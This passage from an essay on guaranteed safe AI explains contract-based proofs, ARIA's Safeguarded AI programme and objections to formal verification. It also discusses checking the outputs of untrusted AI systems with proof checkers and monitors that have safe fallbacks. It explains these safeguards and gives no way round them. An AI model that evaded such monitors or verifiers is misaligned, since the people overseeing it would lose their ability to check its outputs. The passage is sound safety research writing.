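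The theory of safety contracts does not cover these calculations, because a component that fails even once in a thousand uses does not validate its contract. As in the purchasing example, the composition theorem applies only to the runs in which every component complies.

A failure probability also depends on how often each input occurs, while a contract covers every input. Suppose an image classifier fails on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. If another part of the system switches from sending it only daytime images to sending it only night images, its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. An engineer who replaces one component may therefore have to retest the others. If the components have contracts, the others don't need retesting as long as the new component meets the old one's contract.

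### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) want developers to provide formal guarantees for powerful AI systems, partly because of the limits of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of harm.

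The altitude proof has a similar structure. The contracts for the pilot and the airplane make up the world model, and the minimum altitude is the specification. The collision avoidance device takes the place of the AI system.

Proofs are usually much easier to check than to find. An AI system that nobody fully trusts could therefore propose a plan or program along with a proof that it is safe, and a small, trusted checker could verify the proof before anyone uses the plan or program. Nobody would have to understand how the AI system found its answer.

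The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funding agency, has supported this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led for almost three years. According to Ammann's current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI can have economic impact in business- and safety-critical domains.

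The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the agency decided to make the programme's mathematical tools broader and more powerful instead of investing in specialized AI systems that could use them. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the new focus as developing these tools and applying them to cybersecurity. As of October 2026, ARIA is accepting proposals and expects to fund a few projects.

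Cybersecurity is comparatively well suited to proofs because a program's code and the rules of its programming language already describe much of what it can do. Success there would support using AI to write and verify software, but it would be weaker evidence that the approach works for an AI system that drives a car or advises patients.

### Objections and replies

A proof based on a wrong world model may give a false guarantee. A few equations describe an airplane's altitude, but nobody has comparable equations for how people will respond to an AI system's messages or how a new molecule will affect the human body.

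Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a world model can allow a range of outcomes rather than predict exactly what will happen. The altitude proof, for example, assumes only that the airplane climbs at 10 meters per second or more. The system can also monitor its surroundings and switch to a safe mode if they stop matching the model.

This reply works when the range can be both reliable and narrow. In the heating example, if an engineer can be sure only that the room loses less than 3 °C per minute, the contracts no longer guarantee any minimum temperature, because the furnace may supply only 2 °C per minute. A range wide enough to be reliable for human behavior may be too wide to support any useful guarantee.

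The objection applies fully to the sheaf framework. Every contract for a room, an airplane or a person is an empirical claim, and so is the claim that the wiring diagram includes every channel. The framework lets different experts supply and revise different parts of the world model, but it can't show that any part is correct.

Writing the specification is also difficult, because nobody can state in mathematical terms everything that people mean by "harm." A partial specification can still be useful for a component with a narrow task. For example, a guarantee that aircraft stay apart is valuable even if it does not cover noise or fuel consumption. But a general-purpose AI agent can cause harm in many ways that no one listed beforehand. The sheaf framework has the same limitation, since its contracts can only refer to signals at the ports.

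The third difficulty is scale, and the competition results give little reason to expect a direct proof about a large language model's behavior soon. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid this problem when it is enough to verify what the AI system produces, such as a plan, a program or a small controller. The sheaf framework supports this strategy, because a proof about the whole system uses only each component's contract and does not get longer when the network inside a component gets bigger. If a monitor with a safe fallback enforces the contract, nobody has to verify the network.

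The strategy requires a way to check each output before it can do damage. A monitor can compare a payment with a limit almost instantly. But checking that a long program has no security flaws, or that a medical plan is safe, may be as hard as the original problem unless the AI system also supplies a proof. For a medical plan, the proof would again depend on a world model.

Scale also affects the proof about the whole system. Temporal type theory is undecidable, and people have written the existing proofs by hand. AI systems might take over much of this work. The success of Vibecheck suggests they can do so for verification software. But no version of the logic has been published for a proof assistant, so someone would still have to check an AI-written proof by hand.
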